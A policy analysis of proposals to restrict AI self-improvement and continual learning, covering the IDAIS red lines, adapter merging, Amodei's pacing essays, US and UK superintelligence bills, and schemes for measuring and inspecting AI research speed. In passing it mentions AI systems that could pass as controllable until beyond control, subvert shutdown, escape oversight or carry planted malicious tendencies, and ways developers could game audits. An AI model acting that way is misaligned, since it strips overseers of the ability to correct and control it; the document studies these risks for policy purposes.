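A ban could instead require a person to approve every update. The best-known version is a red line from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued at a meeting in Beijing on 10–11 March, says that AI must not be able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit "approval and assistance". The red line also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

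This wording is stricter than it first appears. "Be able to" restricts what a system could do, even if it never does it, so a developer would have to build the assistant so that it could not start its own training. "Approval and assistance" requires a person to take part in the improvement, and someone who clicks a button at the end of an automated process has arguably not assisted. The signatories did not explain whether one approval can cover a year of updates. Bounded learning requires that it can, because the third step lets updates proceed without further approval. If every update needs its own approval, the declaration is of little use to the developer.

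A developer could easily hire enough reviewers. If it has 1,000 customers, each with an assistant that trains nightly, and each review takes ten minutes, the work would take about 167 hours a night, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. But an adapter is a long list of numbers that nobody can read, so the reviewers would be judging the training examples and the test scores, and their approval would be about as reliable as the tests.

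An inspector can check whether the reviewers pay attention by slipping harmful updates into the queue and counting how many they refuse. This would expose a review that had become a formality, but not a harmful change that the tests fail to measure, since a diligent reviewer would miss that too. The signatories partly anticipated this problem by putting the burden on developers to show, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the line. Testing is the realistic option of the three for a large language model that retrains every night.

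The statement is a declaration by scientists and is not legally binding. FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, reports that Chinese officials responded enthusiastically when the scientists presented it to them the next day. Their response is some evidence that a rule based on approval could attract support in more than one country, although officials can welcome a principle without agreeing to enforce it.

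### Restricting closed-loop AI

The post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* proposes a similar limit, in terms borrowed from control engineering. An open-loop system carries out its plan whatever the results, while a closed-loop system can adjust to its results. If an open-loop machine makes too few paperclips, a person has to improve it, whereas a closed-loop machine may be able to improve itself. The proposal would restrict AI that can change its behaviour without a training process that involves a person, probably through a moratorium aimed especially at AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs.

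The author then lists five problems with the idea:

- No system is truly open-loop, because its outputs affect the world that supplies its inputs.
- Two or more open-loop systems can easily form a closed loop when someone combines them.
- A system may be open at one level and closed at another, such as a language model whose weights stay fixed while its notes change.
- A closed-loop AI could pass for an open-loop one until it was beyond control.
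- People will keep improving open-loop AI, which could become dangerous anyway.

The author would adopt the limit despite all this and guesses, without a calculation, that it might make people 20 per cent safer. One reader objected that the proposal achieves safety by crippling AI. The author agreed that it would reduce capabilities, but replied that a government might do so deliberately.

The problem with notes is the most awkward for continual learning, because a rule against closed loops would cover ordinary persistent memory. Another comment suggests a narrower definition, in which a loop is closed only if the system receives an evaluation of its results against some objective. Under that definition, an assistant that scores its own orders and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score would be in a closed loop, but one that writes down "two signatures over £5,000" because a clerk told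 it to would not. This distinction is better than one between notes and weights, though a developer could blur it by having the clerk rate the assistant's work with a button marked "good".

A further comment points out that factories have used closed-loop AI control since the mid-1990s, and that self-driving cars and advanced heating systems use it too. Engineers already limit the rate, direction and size of each adjustment these systems make. This is a kind of bounded learning, and it works. But an engineer setting limits for an oven knows that temperature is what needs limiting, and knows which temperatures are safe. Nobody can identify the weights that make a model good at AI research, or give a safe range for them.

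The warning about combined systems applies to almost every limit discussed so far, because a developer or an inspector would normally check one assistant at a time. CERRE gives the example of an imaginary hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use the score to advise on anaesthetic and to set the alarms on the ward. The first system's provider updates it under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The other two now receive scores outside the range on which their makers tested them, so the alarms may become less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm system and none of the three systems has undergone a substantial modification.

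### A thousand adapters merged into one model

Combining what systems have learned could cause a bigger problem for a ban. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers like the building supplier. Each customer's assistant learns only purchasing, stores its lessons in an adapter of the approved size, and passes every test. The developer's engineers then average the 1,000 adapters and add the result to the main model. For one grid of weights W, with Δ₁ to Δ₁₀₀₀ as the changes that the adapters make to it, the new grid is

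W′ = W + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀₀₀) / 1,000

Each adapter contains a part particular to the customer, such as how to fill in a supplier's form, and a part that all the customers' assistants learned, such as checking a total before sending an order. Suppose the shared part is one-tenth the size of the particular part. An inspector examining any single adapter would find mostly local procedures. When the developer averages 1,000 adapters, the shared part keeps its full size because it is the same in each one. The particular parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, shrinking by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. The shared part is then about three times as large as what remains of the particular parts, so the developer has extracted a general skill from adapters that each held mostly local procedures.

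The size limit does not prevent this. The adapter in the earlier example, made from strips eight numbers wide, can change a 4,096 by 4,096 grid in at most eight independent directions. A thousand such adapters could supply 8,000 directions, more than the grid's 4,096, so in principle their sum can change the grid in any way.

Real adapters would not combine so neatly. Lessons from different firms can interfere with each other, and simply averaging the adapters may damage the model. The engineers could then discard the result and train the main model on the pooled corrections instead. It is also uncertain how much anyone building AI would gain from a model with better office skills.

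| Bound | Effect on the merger |
|---|---|
| Subject area | None, since every adapter learned only purchasing |
| Adapters only | Protects the main weights, but the developer could give every customer the merged result as a new adapter |
| No pooling | Prevents it, if the rule covers adapters as well as records |
| No access to training code | None, since engineers carried out the merger |
| Human approval of each update | None, unless the merger itself needs approval |
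| Restoration | Reverses it, if someone notices and orders it |

EU rules would not have stopped the merger either. The Commission lists weight merging among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and it treats a merger by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. If another company merged the weights, it would use far less compute than the Commission's thresholds. Averaging the adapters takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per grid, or some 10¹⁴ for a model with 500 such grids, and the lower of the two fixed thresholds is more than 200 million times as high.

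ControlAI's narrow rule from 2024 might also permit the merger, because people carried it out and Miotti wanted to leave people free to improve AI. Advocates who worry only about AI doing AI research could accept that, but those who worry about general capability, however it arises, need the rule against pooling. Large laboratories would probably resist this limit more than any other, because it would remove the lead that Patel expects the best model to gain from its customers' work. Companies such as Noeri, whose customers keep their own models, would lose less.

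A softer version would allow pooling but treat every merged model as outside the approved limits. The developer would have to show what the merged model can do and get new permission before any customer received it. This would preserve some of the commercial value of shared learning, but the general model could improve only as often as the regulator granted permission.

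## Limiting how fast AI systems improve

A ban could restrict how quickly a system improves without restricting what it may learn. ControlAI's 2024 plan called for feedback loops slow enough for people to supervise, but it gave no figure, and setting one requires choosing between two speeds.

Learning speed is how quickly a deployed system gets better through use. The building supplier's assistant might take a day or a month to learn the firm's ordering rules. Research speed is how quickly a laboratory improves its models, and it rises when AI takes over part of the laboratory's work. A cap on learning speed would mostly annoy customers. A clerk who explains the two-signature rule doesn't want to wait a month for the assistant to learn it, and a slow assistant ends up knowing the same rule as a fast one. A cap on research speed would restrict companies like Discovery Loop without affecting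 the building supplier.

The best-known proposals of 2026 for limiting speed concern the pace of research, and they came from employees of AI companies, one chief executive and members of Congress. An advocate of a ban who adopted one of these proposals would be borrowing it from people who mostly want AI development to continue.

### The pacing letter and Amodei's essays

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory may prefer a slower race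 but lose if it is the only one to slow down. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

A copy of the list from that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the statement as companies, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. But the signatories asked only for tools, which Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes as a way to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. A government could grant the whole request without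 slowing any laboratory, which probably helps explain why so many people at competing companies could sign.

Dario Amodei asked for more in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
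2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The speed limit is part of the second step, and Amodei gives no rate in his summary of that step. He notes that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and need government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking competition law. He also says pacing does not mean halting training.

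Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not slow research, since a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

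About a week before the essay, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called for coordinated pacing of AI improvement in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). President Trump rejected the idea, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to protect an American monopoly.

The first numbers for a speed limit came on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation, while still calling a pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026),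 a hostile account of the essay, adds that Anthropic exempts safety work and that Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the legal wait.

### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill in the House at the end of August 2026. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office, presents the bill as a direct response to the pacing letter, which by then had more than 1,300 signatories.

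The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to track how well AI systems can do AI research by themselves, but it would not limit how fast those systems improve. NIST already signs agreements with developers to test frontier models before deployment. Under each new agreement, the developer would have to disclose, on request, how much it had used AI to build the model. NIST could ask for any figures the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much of the AI's work no person reviewed, and the method behind the estimate. The tests would also have to cover the model's ability to do AI research.

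The bill places no obligations on a company that doesn't sign an agreement with NIST. Harrigan's office stressed that participation would stay voluntary and that the bill creates no new mandates, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. The bill could even reduce what the government learns, because it forbids NIST from signing a testing agreement without the disclosure terms, and a company that dislikes those terms can decline to be tested. It also depends on testing before deployment, although Whitesides' office itself observes that laboratories' most advanced systems are not always the ones the public sees. The bill does not require NIST to ask what a model learned after release.

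The bill is now H.R. 10180, and PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists its status only as "Introduced". No hearing or vote was publicly known by early December, although the bill's status then is unconfirmed. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that the House Science Committee had passed 11 other AI bills in July but that none had reached the floor. Their main sponsor hoped to combine them for a possible vote in December.

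A separate proposal would require developers of the most capable models to report evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. This duty is stronger than any in the Monitoring Act, but it would still allow developers to continue their work.

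### What a waiting period does to the loop

Amodei's waiting period is the only one of these proposals that would itself slow research, and a simple model shows how. Suppose a laboratory takes 180 days to build a model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. The development times add up to

180 + 90 + 45 + 22.5 + … = 360 days,

so on paper the laboratory gets through an unlimited number of generations within a year. Now suppose it must wait 90 days before using each model for research, and does nothing in the meantime. The intervals become 270, 180, 135 and 112.5 days, and they never fall below 90. The loop can go round at most about four times a year. A 60-day wait would allow six rounds, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26.

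Real laboratories would keep working with their older models during the wait, so new models could arrive more often than in the example. But each gain in research ability would still take 90 days to feed back into research, and that delay prevents the runaway in the example. The rule doesn't limit the size of each gain, so even a very large improvement could satisfy it.

The wait is easier to check than any limit on the rate of progress, because an inspector needs only a date and a record of which model ran which research job, and doesn't have to measure intelligence. At present nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the date or the record. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company also decides where safety research ends and capabilities research begins. This matters because some work is plausibly both. For example, a better method for training models to follow instructions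 makes them easier to control and more useful to an AI researcher.

Continual learning raises a different problem for Anthropic's rule, which applies to newly trained models that advance the frontier. It is unclear whether a model that is updated every night counts as a new model after each update. If it doesn't, the laboratory waits only once, and the model can then keep improving at AI research for years. If every update counts, the laboratory must always do its research with a version at least 60 or 90 days old. This stricter reading is workable, since the laboratory only has to keep dated copies, but legislators would have to write it into the law for the limit to remain effective under continual learning.

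### Four ways to measure acceleration

A law that limited the rate of progress would need an agreed measure of it. The most direct measure would be a model's gain on benchmarks over a year. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later estimate is 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 by September 2026.

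Another benchmark measure is the time horizon, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. A regulator using those tasks could not reliably tell a 20-hour model from a 60-hour one. Any test named in a law would eventually have the same problem, so the law would have to let an agency replace the test.

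Computing power per month is easier to count, because it depends on chips and electricity. But AI research often consists of finding ways to get more from the same chips. If AI agents double the efficiency of training, a laboratory under a fixed monthly cap improves its models as though the cap had doubled. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time, and its framework for regulation, published in June 2026, would eventually replace its compute threshold with one based on capability, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A monthly cap would limit the progress that comes from using more computing power but miss much of the progress that worries the campaigners.

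A third option is the share of research that AI does. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" about 26 per cent of its research and development work, up from almost none in February. To lead a task, Claude has to complete it from start to finish on a simple instruction, with people supervising. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* explains that a version of Claude rated the work with an outside company's scoring system, and people then checked the results. A company under a legal limit would have an incentive to rate more strictly, or to have an engineer approve a step halfway through so the task no longer counted.

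The share also says little about speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35.

The true effect could be smaller if people spend their time checking the AI's work, or larger if AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead or runs experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried. A larger effect is plausible, since Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering.

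Anthropic's test of a sustained twofold acceleration instead measures whether a laboratory is making as much progress each year as it previously made in two. The Straits Times reports that METR's latest measurement, in November, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. According to Freedom Bunker, the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI doing AI research.

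Whether that passes the test depends on whether the test covers all acceleration or only the part caused by AI. If progress went from 1 unit a year to 2, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra unit, then progress without AI would have been 1.2 units. AI multiplied the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. Progress would have reached a limit on total acceleration but would still be below a limit on acceleration caused by AI. "Sustained" also needs a definition, since a few good months may reflect one lucky discovery.

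METR's reading is the most useful of the four for a speed limit because it comes from an outside organization and directly concerns research speed. It is also the hardest for anyone else to check because, according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

### Small updates that add up

Even with a perfect measure of capability, a law would fail if it limited improvement per release instead of improvement over time. Suppose a law forbids any release that scores more than 5 points above the developer's previous one on the Epoch index. A company that releases one model a year, each 15 points better than the last, would break the law, but a company whose model learns continually and gains 0.04 points a day would not, even though its model improves by 14.6 points in a year.

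The remedy is to compare each version with the developer's best version from twelve months earlier. The table adds an illustrative limit of 10 points over that period.

| Release pattern | Largest single gain | Gain over 12 months | Limit of 5 points per release | Limit of 10 points over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One release a year | 15 | 15 | Broken | Broken |
| Four releases a year | 3.75 | 15 | Met | Broken |
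| Daily updates | 0.04 | 14.6 | Met | Broken |

The annual limit would still allow a developer to make no improvements for eleven months and then gain 10 points overnight. Drafters concerned about sudden changes would need both limits.

Measurement error rules out a shorter window, even though one would let regulators notice a breach sooner. Epoch estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so new results can change old scores. Suppose a score may move by up to a point, which is about 24 days of progress at 15 points a year. An annual limit of 10 points is about 0.8 points a month, less than the possible error, so a developer accused of breaking a monthly limit could reasonably attribute the breach to the re-estimate. Over twelve months the same error is a tenth of the limit, which is tolerable except in close cases.

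The annual limit is fairly generous to the continual-learning industry. Learning the building supplier's paperwork rules would hardly change a system's score on a general index. Lessons pooled from thousands of customers might change it noticeably, and a laboratory would then have to choose between using its 10 points for those lessons or for a new training run. This is less restrictive than a ban on pooling, and the regulator doesn't have to trace where each improvement came from.

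It requires the developer to submit unreleased models, because a limit on public releases would permit what Musk described. Legislators would also have to decide whose progress to limit. If every company may gain only 10 points a year, a newcomer 20 points behind can never catch a leader who uses the full allowance. Freedom Bunker quotes the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam's complaint that rules for frontier laboratories let the incumbents "close the club behind them". A limit that applied only above the current best score would let newcomers catch up, but it would also let several companies reach that score very quickly.

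### Inspections on a schedule

Enforcing a twelve-month limit requires repeated measurement. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections. Anthropic's June framework would have large developers publish a risk report at least every six months, and Amodei's embedded evaluators would be present continuously.

Inspections are better suited to limiting research speed than a single check before release. A laboratory can use a model to build its successor for months before any customer sees it, so a check at release may come after the model has done the work that worried people. A single check also becomes less useful at a predictable rate if the deployed model is updated daily. On the figures above, after three months the model would be 3.65 points away from the version that testers saw, and after a year it would be 14.6 points away.

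Calendar dates are a poor way to schedule the inspections, however, because models change more between visits when progress speeds up. A model that gains 15 points a year improves by about 3.75 points between quarterly inspections, and by 7.5 points if the rate of progress doubles. The law could require an inspection every three months or after every 3-point gain, whichever comes first. Developers would then have to test their own models between visits and report the scores honestly.

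Inspectors could also ask about things that no benchmark covers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* recommends that developers understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even after automating the work, and that they have tools to detect AI agents misusing computing power. An inspector can ask the engineers to explain how they made last month's model. If they can't, research is moving too fast for them, regardless of what the index shows. Inspectors could also ask about a risk Patel raises, that customers could plant a hidden malicious tendency in a shared model through what it learns from them.

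The weak point of audits is evaluators' access to the laboratories. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that a company acting in bad faith could easily game a risk report, and that tests and audits are ineffective unless a bad result has consequences. He also thinks that laboratories have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's redacted evidence supports this view. An inspector who finds a breach also cannot undo what a model has already contributed to its successor.

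The check before release is still worth keeping, because inspectors need a baseline and some dangers would cause harm in the first week. Release is also when strangers get access to a model, even one that changes daily. It would be better to check a model before a laboratory first uses it in its own research, check it again before customers get it, and inspect it from then on.

### Reaching the same end point later

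Supporters of a ban object to a speed limit mainly because every developer could obey it and AI could still become impossible to control. If that happened at 60 points above today's best score, developers would get there in four years at 15 points a year, and in six years at the illustrative limit of 10 points. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists on this index, or where it would be.

Representative Greg Casar made the objection the day Amodei's second essay came out. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban such AI.

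Amodei believes that one or two extra years to make models safe before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The delay would also be longer if progress would otherwise have accelerated. At 30 points a year without the limit, developers would reach the imaginary line in two years, so the same limit would delay them by four years instead of two.

But the extra time from a slowdown is useful only if safety research advances during it. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls today's models a "gold mine of insight". If he's right, a slowdown now would allow useful research. However, the hardest problems may appear only in models that don't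 exist yet. Researchers would then need the extra time later, when models are close to the line, whereas a constant speed limit spreads it evenly.

Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi doubts that the company would notice and then stop, and a speed limit alone would not let a regulator make that decision for it. Amodei's fifth principle partly answers this objection. As Common Dreams describes it, the principle would require companies to meet safety thresholds before they advance further, which could stop a laboratory that was well within its annual limit.

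An advocate could therefore accept a limit on how fast AI systems improve as an early measure while still demanding a ban. The limit would place little burden on most continual-learning companies, and it would give the government inspectors and records that a later ban would also need. The political danger is that legislators who have just passed a limit may consider the matter settled.

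## Limiting how general or capable a learning system may become

A ban can prohibit a level of capability regardless of how a system reaches it. The building supplier's assistant could then learn every night, at any speed, as long as it stayed far below that level. ControlAI's 2024 plan included such a rule, a limit on general intelligence, but listed it fourth, after the rule against AIs improving AIs. By 2026, ControlAI's main demand was a ban on superintelligence itself, and it listed automated AI research among the things that could lead there.

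### ControlAI's move from the process to the result

The new approach was in place by December 2025. That month, Miotti told The Epoch Times that governments could prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors "while leaving untouched many benign specialised AI applications", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*.

*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, which Leahy and Alfour wrote for ControlAI in April 2026, explains why superintelligence and its precursors need different treatment. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because a system that nobody can control threatens the government that hosts it as well as everyone else. Precursors such as computing power and today's AI models also have military, scientific and commercial uses, so a country that gave them up alone would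 weaken itself. Leahy and Alfour would restrict precursors through international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

Their reasons for opposing a proposal to stop building data centres in the United States were military and economic. The large benefit to continual-learning companies looks like a side effect. An assistant that learns purchase orders is far from superintelligence, and under this approach nobody has to decide whether its notes or its adapter count as self-improvement.

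Leahy and Alfour also argue that a limit on hardware alone would miss a lot of progress. Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that may have cost about $43,000 to train. An equivalent model now costs about $73.

### What the UK bill bans and what it restricts

ControlAI published its draft law on 7 September 2026, the day before Sobel was due to present it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, had helped ControlAI write it. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government had declined to back the ban but was considering narrower measures.

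ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. After the bill was introduced, Out-Law News quoted a definition that differs from the draft's by one word, and other clauses may also have changed.

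The definition does not mention human-level ability, computing power or learning. Sobel told MPs that superintelligence would be "capable of improving itself", but under the definition a system that learned nothing after release would still qualify if it could defeat the police. It is also unclear how the definition applies to groups. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes the danger as "swarms" of autonomous systems, whereas the draft refers to "an AI system", so a developer might argue that no single system in its swarm meets the definition.

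ControlAI has also used a stricter definition, in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposal to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. The amendment covers systems that can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight "and upend international stability". A system must be able to do all three. One that could disable the British police without disturbing other countries would be superintelligence under the bill but not under the amendment.

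The bill's draft divides precursors into three groups and treats each differently.

| Precursor | What the draft names | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power designed for AI | Make designated suppliers record who uses it and report on its distribution |
| Skills | Cyberattack, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, developing weapons and other dangerous technology | Make developers take precautions against significant improvements |
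| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Ban it |

Ministers could add to each group. Anyone who intentionally engaged in automated AI research would face the same penalties as someone who built superintelligence, up to life imprisonment for an individual.

The bill goes further than the April essay, in which Leahy and Alfour warned that a country would hurt itself by giving up any precursor while others did not. Their argument dealt with computing power and existing AI systems, so it does not strictly contradict the bill. But Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, would still be giving up automated AI research before other countries did.

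### Learning in use under the UK draft

The draft lists neither learning after release nor self-improvement as a precursor. It defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, but this definition only determines which systems the law applies to. A chatbot with fixed weights could also fit it, because it adapts its answers to what people type.

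The ban on automated AI research could affect some learning products. The draft's examples include AI systems that train or optimise other AI systems, generate training signals to improve them, or change their self-correction mechanisms. An assistant that grades its own answers and trains on the results does some of these things.

Two qualifications would probably protect the assistant, because the AI has to carry out research and development "to a substantial extent" and act with "material autonomy". An AI has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the work without a person specifying or approving them before each material stage. For example, a person has approved the training method if an engineer chose it in January and the assistant applies it every night, but no one has approved the method if the assistant invents a new way of grading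 itself in March and starts using it.

The scientists who met in Beijing left open whether one approval could cover a year of updates. The draft seems to allow this, because it requires approval for each material stage of the work, not for each update. But it doesn't define a stage, and companies would have an obvious interest in long ones. Noeri's customers review proposed changes, so they would probably meet the requirement. Discovery Loop would have to show that people approved the direction of its thousands of automated cycles.

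The rules on skills could affect more products. Regulations would have to require developers to screen their training data and ensure that training does not reward precursor skills. Developers would also have to manage ordinary abilities that might carry over into those skills, which is a concern for programming assistants. Cursor's Tab model learns to write better code, and a system that understands code better may also be better at breaking into computers. The draft requires the burden to be proportionate to the risk, so the building supplier would have little to do and Cursor much more.

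If a precursor skill improved significantly anyway, the law would presume that there had been a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The company would commit the offence of recklessness only if it also failed to consider that risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. Ministers would have to set up a self-reporting scheme so that companies that had taken precautions would not be afraid to report accidental results. Such a scheme suits continual learning because a developer may discover a skill only after customers have taught it to the system.

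The draft is much harsher on deliberate improvement. It counts any activity designed to significantly improve a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. A security company that trained a model to find weaknesses in its clients' networks by breaking into them could therefore commit the most serious offence in the bill. This is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's description of precursors as things to monitor and restrict.

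### "Can easily be modified" in the Sanders–Casar Act

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Tex.) announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Their summary that day, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as either an AI system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office the same day, extended the ban to systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

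The sponsors had narrowed their description by the time Sanders introduced the bill on 23 September. Their release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The first version could have covered chatbots already on sale, because they match ordinary people at a broad range of tasks. Neither version specifies whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field.

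The sponsors published the bill's full text with the release. The release's one-sentence definition leaves out "can easily be modified", but the bill itself may retain the phrase. Those words address products just below the banned level of capability, which any such ban has to deal with.

If a limit on capability ignored later modifications, a developer could sell a system that fell just short of the limit and let buyers complete it. American lawmakers dealt with a similar problem in 1994, when their ban on large ammunition magazines included any that someone could readily convert to hold more than ten rounds. Just as a gunsmith can test how readily a magazine converts, regulators could check what happens when an engineer removes a model's restrictions, gives it new tools or trains it for another day.

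The wording is less clear for a system that modifies itself in use. "Modified" may require someone to act on the system, in which case learning during use would not count until the system reached the banned level. But learning may itself be a modification, and an easy one, since people only have to use the product. On that reading, the developer breaks the law on the day of release if ordinary use would eventually bring the system to the banned level.

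If the line is 20 points above the system's present score on the Epoch index, and the system gains 0.04 points a day, it will cross the line after 500 days. A court could judge this modification easy by the effort it takes or slow by the time it takes. Drafters could avoid the dispute by banning systems that would reach the line within twelve months of expected use. At this rate a system would gain 14.6 points in twelve months, so one that started 20 points below the line would be lawful and one that started 10 points below would not.

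Under this rule, the safety margin would widen automatically for systems that learn faster. But regulators would have to forecast how a system will develop, and Pacchiardi and colleagues have shown why such forecasts can fail. A developer whose system learned unexpectedly fast could truthfully say that nobody had predicted it.

The UK draft has no equivalent wording. Its definition covers what a system can do now, but ministers could issue an emergency order if a precursor skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that threatens national security, even if the developer had broken no law. An order could last six months, and ministers could renew it. Emergency orders are probably the better method for a learning system, because officials respond to tests of the system as it is.

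The American bill also covers how AI is developed. Casar said that it targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and the sponsors' release says that it would halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans". Like ControlAI, Sanders and Casar focus first on how capable AI becomes, but they have kept the older concern about self-improvement.

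In the short term, the bill's temporary pause would affect continual learning far more than its permanent ban. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune those systems. If the building supplier's assistant ran on such a model, its nightly adapter training would count as fine-tuning and have to stop. It is debatable whether saving a note about second signatures would "modify" the system.

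After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department could also order companies to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could use this power after the system had changed.

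### Aguirre's test of three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of three properties: autonomy (how far a system can pursue a goal without people directing its steps), generality (the range of tasks it can do), and intelligence (how well it does them). He sees the danger in systems that are strong in all three. His test does not depend on whether a system surpasses people in most fields or threatens a state.

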